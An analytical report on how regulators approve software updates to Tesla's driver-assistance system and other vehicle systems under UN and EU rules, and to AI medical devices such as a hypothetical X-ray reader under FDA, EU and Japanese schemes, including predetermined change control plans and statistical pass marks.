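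Some larger countries were harder to persuade. Sweden indicated it might vote no because of how the system handled speed limits. France at first opposed the system in its existing form, citing speed and driver monitoring, and later said it would run its own tests. Germany's transport minister publicly supported quick EU-wide approval in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*), although Germany had not accepted the Dutch approval for its own roads.

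Tesla then changed the product. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that the RDW approved the changes at the start of November, including a cut in the maximum speed offset from 50 to 10 per cent. Jakobi adds that the offset returns to zero each time the car starts, so it is arguably no longer a default. Inattentive drivers now get earlier warnings, and drivers must hold the wheel above 130 km/h. Tesla dropped the name Full Self-Driving, which critics considered misleading, and the RDW approved Tesla Assisted Driving in its place.

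The member states have not yet voted. Their committee discussed the application in May and June, and national authorities expected a decision in October. In late November the Commission moved the next meeting to 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Jakobi describes a letter in which the Commission wrote that everyone involved still considered further technical changes necessary. On 4 December France's transport minister announced that France would vote in favour. His ministry had asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely in France.

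In early December 2026, the system was legal in the Netherlands and about a dozen other EU countries under provisional approvals. Another postponement would leave these approvals in place, because the six-month period in Article 39 begins only when the Commission formally refuses.

### Ford's narrower exemption

Ford has also used Article 39 to get its BlueCruise system approved for hands-off driving on motorways, according to the RDW. BMW obtained approval for a similar function in the iX3 under Regulation 171 itself, as Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports. An exemption is available only for something the rules do not allow, so Ford presumably applied before the 01 series made ordinary approval possible.

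Ford's exemption let it offer one new function on the simplest type of road, and the general rule later covered that function. Tesla's request is much broader because it includes towns and country roads. The safety council ETSC wrote in a letter to the RDW, *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), that the system appeared to go beyond even the 02 series. If so, Tesla still needs its exemption even though that series has been adopted.

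### Evidence first, or one authority for all?

The main argument for exemptions is that regulators can learn from real use before they set a general rule. By mid-June 2026, about ten weeks after the Dutch approval, cars with FSD Supervised had driven roughly 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without "relevant incidents", according to the RDW. A clean record of that length would rule out failures more frequent than one in 8 million kilometres, compared with one in 600,000 for the test driving.

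The Dutch record also comes from ordinary owners, who may supervise less diligently than test drivers. But the RDW does not say what counts as a relevant incident or how many of those kilometres were driven with the system switched on. The distance is still too short to show much about fatal crashes. The data also predate the November changes, so they describe a version Tesla has since replaced. They are probably still useful here, because the known changes made the system more restrictive.

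Writing the rule first does not guarantee better evidence. UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that when WP.29's working party discussed the 02 series in January 2026, China's representative asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough. Norway asked a similar question and worried that the new text brought driver assistance too close to automated driving. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. The working party's chair said it would welcome safety data from all delegations, and the working party adopted the draft at the same session.

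ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* argues against letting a single exemption decide so much. Articles 39 and 40 together, it says, turn a vote on exempting one product into a major policy decision, because authorisation obliges the Commission to seek a change in the rules. Yet the committee meets in private, and outside groups have no formal way to question the evidence. Traficom expects the rule change to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the technology.

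The quality of the evidence is also in dispute. A Reuters investigation found it thinner than Tesla claims, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026). Reuters had already reported in June, as ETSC told transport ministers, that Tesla presented misleading safety data to European regulators. The RDW points to its own tests and checks, but outsiders cannot easily verify these because it withholds some material as commercially sensitive. Acceptance by other countries adds little evidence if, like Slovenia, they rely on the Dutch assessment, since twelve such decisions may all rest on one set of tests.

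The speed offset suggests that the objection is partly right. The RDW had approved a system that could exceed the speed limit by 50 per cent, under a procedure that requires at least equivalent safety. Other governments disagreed, and Tesla changed the system because it needed the votes of populous countries. The RDW's decision was therefore not final, but Dutch drivers had the higher setting for almost seven months. After an EU-wide authorisation, an individual country could no longer obtain such changes simply by refusing to accept the approval.

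After a yes vote, the harder problem would be writing a rule for every maker from evidence about Tesla's cars, cameras and driver monitoring. The drafters would have to work out which of these features make hands-off driving in a town acceptable, and turn them into requirements that a weaker system would fail. The Commission can only propose such a text, and the countries that apply the regulation would have to adopt it. One of them, Norway, already had reservations about the 02 series.

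## Deciding when an update needs a new approval

Tesla's changes of November 2026 went to the RDW for approval. No authority could examine every update to every car and medical device this way, and most updates, such as correcting a spelling mistake in a menu, are too harmless to need it. Regulators therefore need a test for which updates require a new approval, and someone to apply it. For both cars and medical devices, manufacturers make most of these decisions.

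### Revision, extension or new approval

Paragraph 10 of Regulation 157, the automated lane keeping rule, requires the maker to notify the approval authority of every modification to the approved vehicle type. The authority then decides how to treat each one.

The lightest treatment is a revision, used when details in the maker's file have changed but the authority considers appreciable adverse effects unlikely. The authority issues corrected pages, marked with the date and nature of the change, without any repeat testing. A new supplier for an identical sensor bracket might qualify.

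An extension adds to the existing approval and gets its own serial number. A change needs an extension if it calls for further tests or inspections, if it alters anything on the approval form, or if the maker wants approval under a newer version of the rules. The form includes the system's maximum speed, so Mercedes's increase from 60 to 95 km/h could not be treated as a revision. The form also includes the version number of the maker's safety documentation, so the rules, read literally, require an extension even for a minor new edition.

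The authority can also decide, in consultation with the maker, that the changed vehicle needs a new approval. The regulation sets no threshold for this decision. The closest it comes is its definition of a vehicle type, which requires that vehicles of one type not differ in essential aspects such as the system's characteristics and design. Engineers could disagree about whether retraining a network changes the design when the cameras, computer and network layout stay the same.

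One condition for a revision in the United Nations text on automated lane keeping is that "the foot controls still meet the requirements". The drafters presumably copied this clause from a rule about pedals, since foot controls have little to do with lane keeping. The mistake is harmless, but it suggests that the modification procedure uses standard wording from older regulations and that nobody reconsidered it for software that learns.

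### The check before each update

Under UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates, the carmaker first decides whether an update needs a new approval. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and its text is in the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) and Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*. The carmaker must run a software update management system, a set of company procedures for preparing, checking, recording and delivering updates. The approval authority or a technical service audits these procedures, and the authority issues a certificate valid for at most three years. RDW, the Dutch authority, also keeps checking during that time, according to its *Software updates*. A carmaker without a certificate cannot get new vehicle types approved under the regulation, but if a certificate expires, the carmaker's existing approvals remain valid.

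Before releasing an update, the maker must work out and record:

- whether the update affects an approved system or any of the parameters used to approve it
- whether it adds, alters or switches on a function that was absent or disabled when the vehicle was type-approved
- whether entries in the approval file need changing, and whether the old test results still cover the vehicle
- whether it affects anything else the vehicle needs for safe operation, or changes the vehicle's functions compared with when it was registered.

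If an update only changes the colours of the navigation map, the maker can record its purpose, the systems it affects and the successful checks, then release it without seeking approval. If an update changes how the car steers on a motorway, the maker should conclude that it affects an approved system and seek approval from the authority. Each record must state whether the maker sought approval, so an auditor can later find the updates released without it and examine the reasoning.

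For learned software, the hardest of these questions is whether the old test results still apply. Braking tests remain valid if an engineer changes the radio, but retraining a network may change all of its parameters. On a strict reading, the laboratory therefore tested different software, and the maker would have to submit every retraining to the authority. On a looser reading, the old results still cover the car if the maker repeats the tests and the new network does equally well. The regulation doesn't settle which reading applies, and carmakers have reason to prefer the looser one because they would have to submit fewer updates.

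The regulation also covers how updates are delivered. For example, if an over-the-air installation fails, the car must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, the rules have also applied in the EU since July 2026 to new complete vehicles of existing types if, after registration, the maker sends out updates that affect approved characteristics.

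### A number for the approved software

A type-approval number does not include the software version, so Regulation 156 adds the RX Software Identification Number (RXSWIN), where X is the number of a regulation. The R157SWIN, for instance, identifies all the software in a car that matters to its approval for automated lane keeping. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic socket. If the maker chooses not to store it in the car, the inspector must be able to read the software versions through the socket instead, and the maker must declare those versions to the authority.

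The maker must change the number when a software modification leads to an extension or a new approval. After smaller modifications, the number can stay the same, so two cars with the same R157SWIN may be running different software. The maker must therefore keep a register of the software versions behind each number. The register includes checksums or similar codes that can be used to check whether anyone has altered the software files. If a car's data recorder contains only the R157SWIN, a crash investigator will need this register, and probably other company records, to find out which version was in use.

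The original regulation made these numbers optional. In November 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs, WP.29 voted 42 to none to adopt a new version, the 01 series, which makes them compulsory for software updates after registration. A document in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* interprets the new text to mean that every approval assessed during an update needs its own number, unless the maker plans no updates for that system.

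The other regulations also need provisions for the numbers. France drafted amendments to 15 of these regulations, and the version that reached WP.29's working party on automated vehicles covered 13, on subjects from brakes to speed limiters. The carmakers' association OICA doubted that the amendments would add much and warned of circular references to Regulation 156, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026).

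Regulation 157 already contains a circular rule of this kind. The maker must change the R157SWIN if a modification leads to an extension of the approval, but the R157SWIN is on the approval form, and any change to the form is a reason for an extension. The identifier therefore does not help anyone decide whether an update needs an extension, because it only records that decision after someone has made it.

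In September 2026 the task force on software updates considered changes to the package. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* describes one that would drop a proposed requirement that automated lane keeping and driver assistance systems comply with the 01 series. The working party did not adopt the package that month and asked for official copies of the amended text for its next session.

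### Cars already on the road

In a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, Zastrow (2021) said Regulation 156 aims to ensure that a vehicle's software "is and stays compliant" with its approval. Keeping software compliant is harder for cars already sold, which gradually diverge from those in production.

A carmaker might fit a better camera to its cars from 2026 and write new driving software that depends on it. Owners of older cars would then need a separate version. Regulation 157 lets the maker get a new approval just for the software of cars already registered, and the testing agency should avoid repeating tests where possible. After the last car leaves the factory, production does not count as finally discontinued while the maker intends to get updates approved for cars in use.

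Countries must also keep granting extensions under earlier versions of Regulation 157, so an update to an older car does not have to meet requirements that WP.29 added later. This is sensible because a software update cannot give a car longer-range sensors, but it means the authority may judge updates to two similar cars under different versions of the rules.

Some of the legal basis is still missing. An action plan from November 2025, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, notes that manufacturers must show compliance at specific points in time, no longer just when a vehicle reaches the market. It calls for a numbering system for approvals that cover software updates. GlobalAutoRegs' later *Request for guidance on vehicle compliance after the end of production* asks on what legal basis UN Regulations can impose duties after production ends, and which authority those duties concern. It also raises the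 safety of vehicles whose manufacturer has shut down. Nobody would then be left to check or repair their software.

### Which authority certifies the update system

Governments recognise each other's type approvals but have been less willing to do the same for certificates of management systems. In September 2025, several delegations opposed recognising these certificates automatically, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025).

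Germany had found a case in which one authority issued the certificate and another granted the type approval, which caused problems with assessment and enforcement. In May 2026 Germany, France, Britain, Luxembourg and the Netherlands proposed that an authority should refuse type approval unless it had issued the certificate itself. The proposal covered Regulation 156 and its companion on cybersecurity, Regulation 155.

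Manufacturers objected that a management system belongs to a whole company, while a company typically uses several approval authorities for its vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *Position on GRVA/2026/30* (2026) sets out three trade associations' argument that several authorities would have to certify the same system, and that the legal consequences would be unclear if somebody challenged one of the certificates. The associations wanted authorities to be able to accept each other's certificates by agreement. An earlier submission pointed out that ISO 9001 certificates have no such restriction.

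The comparison with ISO 9001 is not quite fair, because a factory's quality certificate supports an approval whose main evidence is a tested product. A certificate for an update system has to justify trust in decisions that the maker will take later, often without the authority seeing them, so the authority has good reason to want first-hand knowledge of how the maker decides. Still, a fourth audit of the same procedures is unlikely to find much that the first three missed.

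The task force discussed the question in September 2026 without reaching consensus. Later that month the working party adopted an amended version of the single-authority rule, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026). WP.29 is due to vote on it in March 2027.

### When an American device needs another 510(k)

American law has a more explicit threshold. FDA says the maker of a 510(k) device needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The same rules apply to our X-ray reader, although FDA first authorised it through De Novo.

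The word "could" matters because the maker has to decide before anyone has used the changed device. "Affect" also covers large improvements in effectiveness. Adding a second disease to the X-ray reader's output would be a major change in intended use, even if the reader detected pneumonia exactly as before.

The maker applies this test itself. If it concludes that a change falls below the threshold, it records its reasons in an internal document called a "letter to file" and releases the change. The FDA does not review the letter before the release, although an inspector may read it later. The FDA's general guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change*, has an appendix on how to document such decisions.

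FDA has had separate guidance for software changes since 2017, when it issued *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change*. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, and the trade magazine MPO, in *Regulatory Perspectives*, both summarized the 2016 draft's main questions for deciding whether a change needs a new submission.

| Software change | New 510(k)? |
|---|---|
| Only strengthens cybersecurity, without affecting anything else | Typically no |
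| Only returns the device to the specifications of its last cleared version | Most likely no |
| Could create or alter a hazardous situation | Likely |
| Requires a new safeguard against significant harm | Likely |
| Could significantly affect clinical performance | Likely |

The Digital Medicine Society's summary of the guidance adds that substantial modifications to an algorithm are likely to need a submission. People could still disagree about whether a network retrained on 5 per cent more images has been substantially modified.

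The threshold has been politically sensitive. The law firm Sidley (2017) reports that the FDA tried to replace its 1997 guidance in 2011. Industry claimed that the new text would enormously increase the number of submissions, and in 2012 Congress took the unusual step of withdrawing it by law. The FDA did not issue its final guidance on software changes until 2017. A lower threshold would let the FDA see more changes, but the agency would have to review them all, and patients would wait longer for improvements. Makers can now avoid some submissions by getting a plan for foreseeable changes authorised in advance.

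### Europe's "significant change"

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) uses "significant change" more narrowly than an American reader might expect. Article 120 lets makers keep selling devices certified under the older directives until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device. They lose this right for any device whose design or intended purpose they significantly change, and must get the changed version certified under the new law before selling it. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, whose members represent national authorities, generally treats bug fixes and security updates as insignificant, but a changed algorithm can be significant.

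Under the rule, how much assessment a change needs depends on the age of the certificate. A maker with an old certificate may postpone a useful retraining because releasing the retrained model would require a full assessment under the new regulation. A competitor with a new certificate could have the same retraining assessed as a change.

For devices certified under the new regulation, the procedure depends on risk. Makers of certain high-risk devices need the notified body's approval for any change that could affect safety and performance or the conditions of use. The notified body decides whether the change needs a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. For lower-risk devices, probably including our X-ray reader, the notified body's contract must cover the maker's reporting of changes, and the notified body must have procedures for judging how significant they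 are. The EU's AI Act has a separate test, called "substantial modification".

### One retrained network under three sets of rules

A developer might retrain a detection network on more data. The same invented figures can describe a lane keeping system that detects vehicles and the X-ray reader. In both, one case in ten is difficult. The difficult cases are vehicles at night for the lane keeping system and images taken at the bedside with a portable machine for the X-ray reader.

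| Cases | Share of all cases | Old network detects | New network detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 94% | 96% |
| Night or bedside | 10% | 94% | 88% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 95.2% |

The new network misses 4.8 per cent of cases overall, down from 6, but the miss rate in the difficult group has doubled from 6 to 12 per cent.

**Lane keeping system.** The carmaker has to ask whether the old test results still cover the car. If those tests took place in daylight, repeating them will show an improvement, and the maker may conclude that no application is necessary. If the maker discovers that the new network is worse at night, it cannot offset this against the gain by day, because Regulation 157 requires it to show that the system does not raise risk in any safety-relevant scenario compared with manual driving. The new network may still be acceptable if it is worse at night than the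 old one, as long as it meets that standard. The maker might also have to limit the car's speed in the dark, because the regulation requires ways of compensating when conditions shorten the sensors' range. This limit would need testing, so the maker would probably need an extension.

**X-ray reader in the United States.** Patients who have their X-rays taken in bed are often too ill to stand, and a missed pneumonia could delay their treatment. The change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so the maker should submit a new 510(k) unless the FDA has authorised a plan that covers the retraining. But if the maker has measured only average accuracy, it will see a small gain and may write a letter to file. The FDA might then learn of the problem only through an inspection or complaints from hospitals.

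**X-ray reader in the EU.** If the maker had an old certificate, updating the network would risk its transitional right to sell the device, so the maker might keep the old network. That would leave bedside patients better off and everyone else slightly worse off. With a new certificate, the maker's contract would require it to report the change to the notified body, which would judge whether the change was significant.

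Under each set of rules, the outcome depends on whether the maker checked the right subgroup, and even a maker that did may not recognise the problem. A test set with 1,000 pneumonia patients would contain about 100 bedside cases, of which the old network would miss about 6 and the new one about 12. With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Small losses that add up

A decline can also go unnoticed when it happens in stages. Suppose the X-ray reader gets three updates, each of which lowers the share of pneumonia cases it detects in bedside images by one percentage point. The company treats a loss of more than two points as significant.

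| Version | Detects | Compared with previous release | Compared with approved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 94% | | |
| First update | 93% | −1 point | −1 point |
| Second update | 92% | −1 point | −2 points |
| Third update | 91% | −1 point | −3 points |

Each update passes if the company compares it with the previous release, but the third update fails against the approved version. By then the device misses 9 per cent of cases instead of 6.

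The FDA dealt with this problem in guidance from the 1990s, long before machine learning was common in devices. The guidance told makers to compare each changed device with the one the agency had most recently cleared. Makers need a new 510(k) once a change, "or the sum of the incremental changes", crosses the threshold. Arnold & Porter's *Time for a Reboot* (2016) notes that the draft software guidance kept this baseline. In our example, the company could document the first two updates in letters to file but would have to submit a new 510(k) for the third.

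If the FDA then clears the third update, the baseline moves to 91 per cent and further losses are measured from there. The agency examines the device before deciding and may refuse clearance. But losses can still accumulate across several clearances, as they can along a line of predicates.

The older baseline also makes a decline easier to detect. A company would need roughly 9,500 pneumonia cases for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 94 to 93 per cent at the usual level of statistical significance. For a fall from 94 to 91 per cent, it would need about 1,200. Running both versions on the same images reduces these numbers, but a company that compares only neighbouring releases still has to detect smaller differences.

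Vehicle rules have more than one baseline:

| Rule | What the maker compares the update with |
|---|---|
| Regulation 156, new or altered functions | The vehicle when it was type-approved |
| Regulation 156, functions of an individual car | The vehicle when it was registered |
| Regulation 157, driving performance | Fixed requirements and a competent, careful driver |
| FDA, new 510(k) | The most recently cleared version |
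| EU, device with an old certificate | The design and purpose certified under the old directive |
| EU, device with a new certificate | The approved device, including approved changes |

None of these baselines is simply the previous release. The EU's device rules don't explicitly require small changes to be added up, but comparing each changed version with the approved device would have that effect.

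Fixed requirements limit drift, but they also let a maker use up its safety margin. Regulation 157 requires sensors to reach 150 metres ahead at 130 km/h. If an approved system reaches 180 metres and three updates each shorten that range by 10 metres, the car still complies, but drivers have lost 30 metres of warning. The authority would have grounds to intervene if the maker had declared 180 metres in the approval file, because that entry would now be wrong. If the maker had declared only the required 150 metres, the file would still be correct.

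To use the approved version as a baseline, the maker has to keep it working and test it on current data. Suppose that hospitals have bought new portable X-ray machines since the approval, and that the approved network detects only 90 per cent of pneumonia cases on images from these machines. If the third update detects 91 per cent on the same images, a comparison with the approved version would not block the update. But the FDA based its approval on a detection rate of 94 per cent.

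## Approving future changes in advance

When a company first applies to the FDA for approval of software that reads X-rays, it can guess that it will retrain the software on more images and adapt it to new X-ray machines as hospitals buy them. It can include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in its application, which lists these changes and explains how the company will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the software, the company can release the listed changes without a new submission, provided they pass the tests.

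The plan is meant for changes that would otherwise need a new 510(k) or the equivalent for other devices. Smaller changes don't belong in it, and the maker documents them in its own files as before.

### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA proposed these plans in a discussion paper in April 2019 to help makers improve their models with data from real use. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under it, a change consistent with a cleared or approved plan needs neither a new 510(k) nor a supplement to a premarket approval. The section covers every type of device, not only those with AI, and plans are optional, as officials explained in a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025).

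Section 515C also keeps unreviewed changes from becoming the standard for competing products. A competitor whose predicate has a plan must compare its product with the version the FDA authorised, without any changes made later under the plan. Suppose the X-ray reader has since been retrained five times under its plan. The competitor cannot use the fifth retrained version as its standard unless the FDA has cleared that version in a later submission.

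The FDA published draft guidance for AI-enabled devices in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), on 4 December 2024. In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) found few differences between the two, except that the final version covers all AI instead of only machine learning. The guidance isn't binding, so a maker may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

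The agency reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The changes seem to have been political. The FDA removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy, according to The FDA Group (2025) in *RA/QA News Roll*, a newsletter for regulatory staff. The agency probably cut the December text's citation of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and its definitions of AI and machine learning, which came from a Biden executive order. The method appears to be the same. The FDA's summary of the new version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes the same three-part plan, and Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, mention a flowchart and example scenarios, which the December text also had.

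### What the maker writes down

A plan begins with a description of modifications. The FDA recommends that it cover a limited number of specific changes, each of which the maker can test. The X-ray reader's plan might list retraining on more images to find more cases of pneumonia, and accepting images from additional portable X-ray machines. For each change, the maker gives its reasons and says how often it expects to release updates and whether every hospital will get the same version.

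The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will carry out and check each change. It covers four subjects.

**Data.** The maker explains where new images will come from, which patients it will include and how it will determine which of them had pneumonia. If radiologists decide this, the maker states in the protocol how many will read each image and how they will settle disagreements. The maker must keep test images away from the model's developers, and those images should generally come from different hospitals than the training images. It must also plan to replace old images as equipment and patients change.

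**Retraining.** The protocol identifies the parts of the software that may change. Some changes, such as adding layers to the network, need their own justification. The maker also states what will prompt retraining, such as a certain number of new images or signs that the incoming data have shifted.

**Evaluation.** The maker commits in advance to its measures, statistical tests and pass marks. It compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. The comparison with the original is meant to catch small losses that add up over several releases. The maker must also check performance that it did not intend to change.

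**Release.** The maker describes how it will install the update, tell users about it, revise the labelling and monitor the results. The FDA asks whether there are criteria for going back to the previous version, and whether the maker will run earlier patients' data through the new model and tell those patients if the result differs in a clinically important way. This could be awkward for a hospital if it learns that the old version missed a patient's pneumonia months before.

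The third part is the impact assessment, in which the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against particular groups, and then considers the changes together. For example, retraining might make the X-ray reader more sensitive to faint shadows, and a new portable machine might produce more faint shadows in healthy lungs. Each change could pass alone, but the two together could cause too many false alarms.

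The FDA reviews all three parts of the plan with the device. If the agency still finds the plan deficient after revisions, the maker can withdraw the plan and get the device authorised without it.

### Changes that a plan cannot cover

A change under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. It should generally also not alter the indications for use (the conditions and patients the device is for), because the FDA finds most such changes too hard to judge in advance. Exceptions include naming an additional compatible component. The agency illustrates these limits with hypothetical devices.

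| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software for doctors | Use on other phones with a good enough camera | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Finding more misplaced tubes, working with more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |
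| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |

In the intensive care example, the maker retrains the model and finds that it can now predict trouble. This might well save lives, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker cannot advertise the new ability without going back to the FDA. In the ventilator example, the change is on the list, but the maker still needs a new submission because it could not follow the protocol's method for deciding which settings were right.

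### Automatic updates and local versions

The FDA will consider plans that include continuous learning. It says these plans are more complex to review, suggests that makers limit how far automatic updates can go, and recommends that makers discuss such plans with the agency before applying. When the final guidance came out, Healthcare Dive reported that AI-enabled devices on the market were locked, meaning they did not continue learning in use.

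A plan can also allow different versions for different hospitals or patients. The maker must say which local conditions justify a difference, and the labelling must describe the version each site uses. In the FDA's ventilator example, only the hospitals concerned receive the retrained model.

Local versions are harder to test because each hospital has fewer patients. A large company can collect hundreds of confirmed pneumonia cases from many hospitals, but a small hospital may see too few to show that its own version is good enough.

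### A pass mark for the X-ray reader

A hypothetical plan for the X-ray reader sets a pass mark for sensitivity, the share of actual pneumonia cases that the reader detects. The lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity must be at least 0.87. Using the interval allows for the chance that a version was tested on an easy set of cases.

Under one common method, the Wilson interval, the lower bound is

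(*p* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the share of cases detected, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96.

| Version | Cases detected | Sensitivity in the test | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 372 of 400 | 93% | 0.901 | May ship |
| B | 356 of 400 | 89% | 0.856 | May not ship |
| B, with a larger test | 1,424 of 1,600 | 89% | 0.874 | May ship |

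Version B detected more than 87 per cent of the 400 test cases, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be below 87 per cent. If the maker had planned for 1,600 cases and Version B had detected the same share, there would be enough evidence to release it.

With 400 cases, a version must detect at least 362, or 90.5 per cent. This protects patients but is hard on makers, because a version with a true sensitivity of 90 per cent, above the required 87, would fail about six times in ten.

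The requirement is even harder to meet for a small group of patients. If one pneumonia case in ten comes from a bedside image, the test contains 40 such cases, and the reader would have to detect 39 of them to meet the same bound. The maker can collect more bedside images or propose a weaker requirement for that group. If the plan tests only the overall figure, it could allow the retrained network from the earlier example, which did better on average but missed twice as many bedside cases.

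A sensible plan also needs a pass mark for specificity, the share of patients without pneumonia whose images the reader correctly leaves unmarked. Otherwise the maker could reach perfect sensitivity by having the reader mark every image. Because the approved reader detected 94 per cent of cases, well above the minimum sensitivity, the plan should limit how far below 94 per cent a new version may fall.

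### When an update fails

Version B must stay off the market unless the maker can resolve the failure. Under the FDA's guidance, the protocol should state that the maker will record any failure it cannot resolve and will not release the change. The maker may repeat the test if it investigates and finds a cause unrelated to the plan. For example, if a file error had paired 20 of the images with the wrong patients' diagnoses, it would be reasonable to correct the error and test again.

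The maker has a conflict of interest because it conducts this investigation and wants to release the update. A company is likely to look much harder for mislabelled images after a failure than after a pass. Correcting only the mistakes that count against the new version would raise its score without improving the reader. A stricter protocol would have someone check the labels before the test, when nobody knows the result.

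The maker can also retrain the network and try again, or ask the FDA to authorise the version that failed. But it may not release a significant change that departs from the plan. If it did, the device would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded" under federal law, and the FDA could seek a seizure or an injunction.

### The danger of using one test set repeatedly

Repeated attempts weaken the test even if nobody cheats. Suppose the maker trains 20 versions of the reader, each with a true sensitivity of exactly 87 per cent, and tests them all on the same 400 cases. A version must detect at least 90.5 per cent of the cases to pass, and each has about a 2 per cent chance of doing so by luck. If their results were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. The real chance would be lower, since similar networks tend to miss the same cases.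 But if one did pass, the maker would publish a sensitivity of at least 90.5 per cent, well above the true figure.

Developers may also notice from the results that the reader keeps missing pneumonia behind the heart, and then adjust it until it detects those cases. Only part of that improvement will carry over to patients outside the 400 in the test.

The FDA does not prohibit reusing test data, but it asks makers who plan to do so how they will avoid learning too much about the cases. The surest solution is a new test set for every release, although a maker that updates its reader monthly would then need 4,800 confirmed pneumonia cases a year. Precautions that require fewer new cases include limiting the number of attempts, replacing some of the cases each time, and having an outside laboratory keep the images and report only whether a version passed.

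A similar problem arises if the maker uses a language model to grade its software's answers and chooses updates by those grades. The updates may raise the grades without helping patients. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance sets no standards for validating such a grader. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the agency suggested retesting modified devices against benchmarks, but did not say what evidence it would want for a change selected in this way. The article proposes that makers document an independent clinical evaluation of each such change. That would help only if the evaluators used cases and standards that the grader had not influenced.

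### A real update

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease. The makers updated it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device through the De Novo pathway. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, and no patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. Before release, the makers also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

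This protocol is stronger than a single pass mark for average performance. The fixed targets limit how far overall accuracy can fall over several updates. The subgroup comparison could catch a loss like the one in bedside images, if the group includes enough patients. But because it compares each update with the previous version, small losses in one group could still add up.

### Few makers use plans

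*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 devices it counted for 2024, or 16.7 per cent, had a predetermined change control plan. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. American companies made 17 of the 28. Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* reports plans in 30 of 295 clearances of AI-enabled devices in 2025, about 10 per cent. The two counts may have used different criteria, so the share may not have fallen, but there is no sign of rapid growth.

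Patryk Dabek and colleagues examined plans from 2023 to 2025 in a research letter in JAMA Health Forum. They called the low use of plans a "missed opportunity" to improve devices, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices*. That may be too harsh on the makers, because a company that expects to update its software once in three years may find an ordinary submission cheaper than designing and defending a plan. Others may be waiting to see whether plans save time. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* notes that there was little information on whether plans delivered the promised efficiencies.

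The public record doesn't settle the question either. The FDA recommends that public summaries include the planned changes, test methods, performance requirements and ways of informing users, but makers may leave out trade secrets. Makers should state on the labelling that the device has a plan and, where appropriate, describe changes already made and current performance. Outsiders can therefore count authorised plans much more easily than the updates released under them, or the versions that failed and were never released.

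The summaries also often omit facts needed to judge the tests. Of the 168 devices from 2024, fewer than half had a summary that reported patients' sex, and only 15.5 per cent had one reporting race or ethnicity. A doctor could read that a plan includes subgroup testing without learning whether the original test included many patients like hers.

### Japan, Canada and Britain

Japan had a similar scheme before Congress passed section 515C. IDATEN (Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice) took effect in September 2020. A maker asks the authorities to confirm a plan for improving an approved device. The maker can then make each planned change after notifying them, without applying for another approval. Like section 515C, the scheme is not limited to AI.

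Notification is an important difference between the Japanese and American systems. Under an American plan, the maker of a 510(k) device ordinarily records a conforming change in its own files, and the FDA may not get a summary until the next submission. The Japanese authorities at least get a list of the changes that makers have put into use. Notification would be a modest addition to the American system, and if the FDA published the notices, researchers could find out how often makers use their plans.

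In October 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published five principles for these plans. A plan should be limited to specific changes, reflect the device's risks, be based on evidence, be transparent to users and cover the device's whole life. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* adds that the anticipated changes should be clearly defined and verifiable. The EU's AI Act makes an exception for changes a provider has determined in advance.

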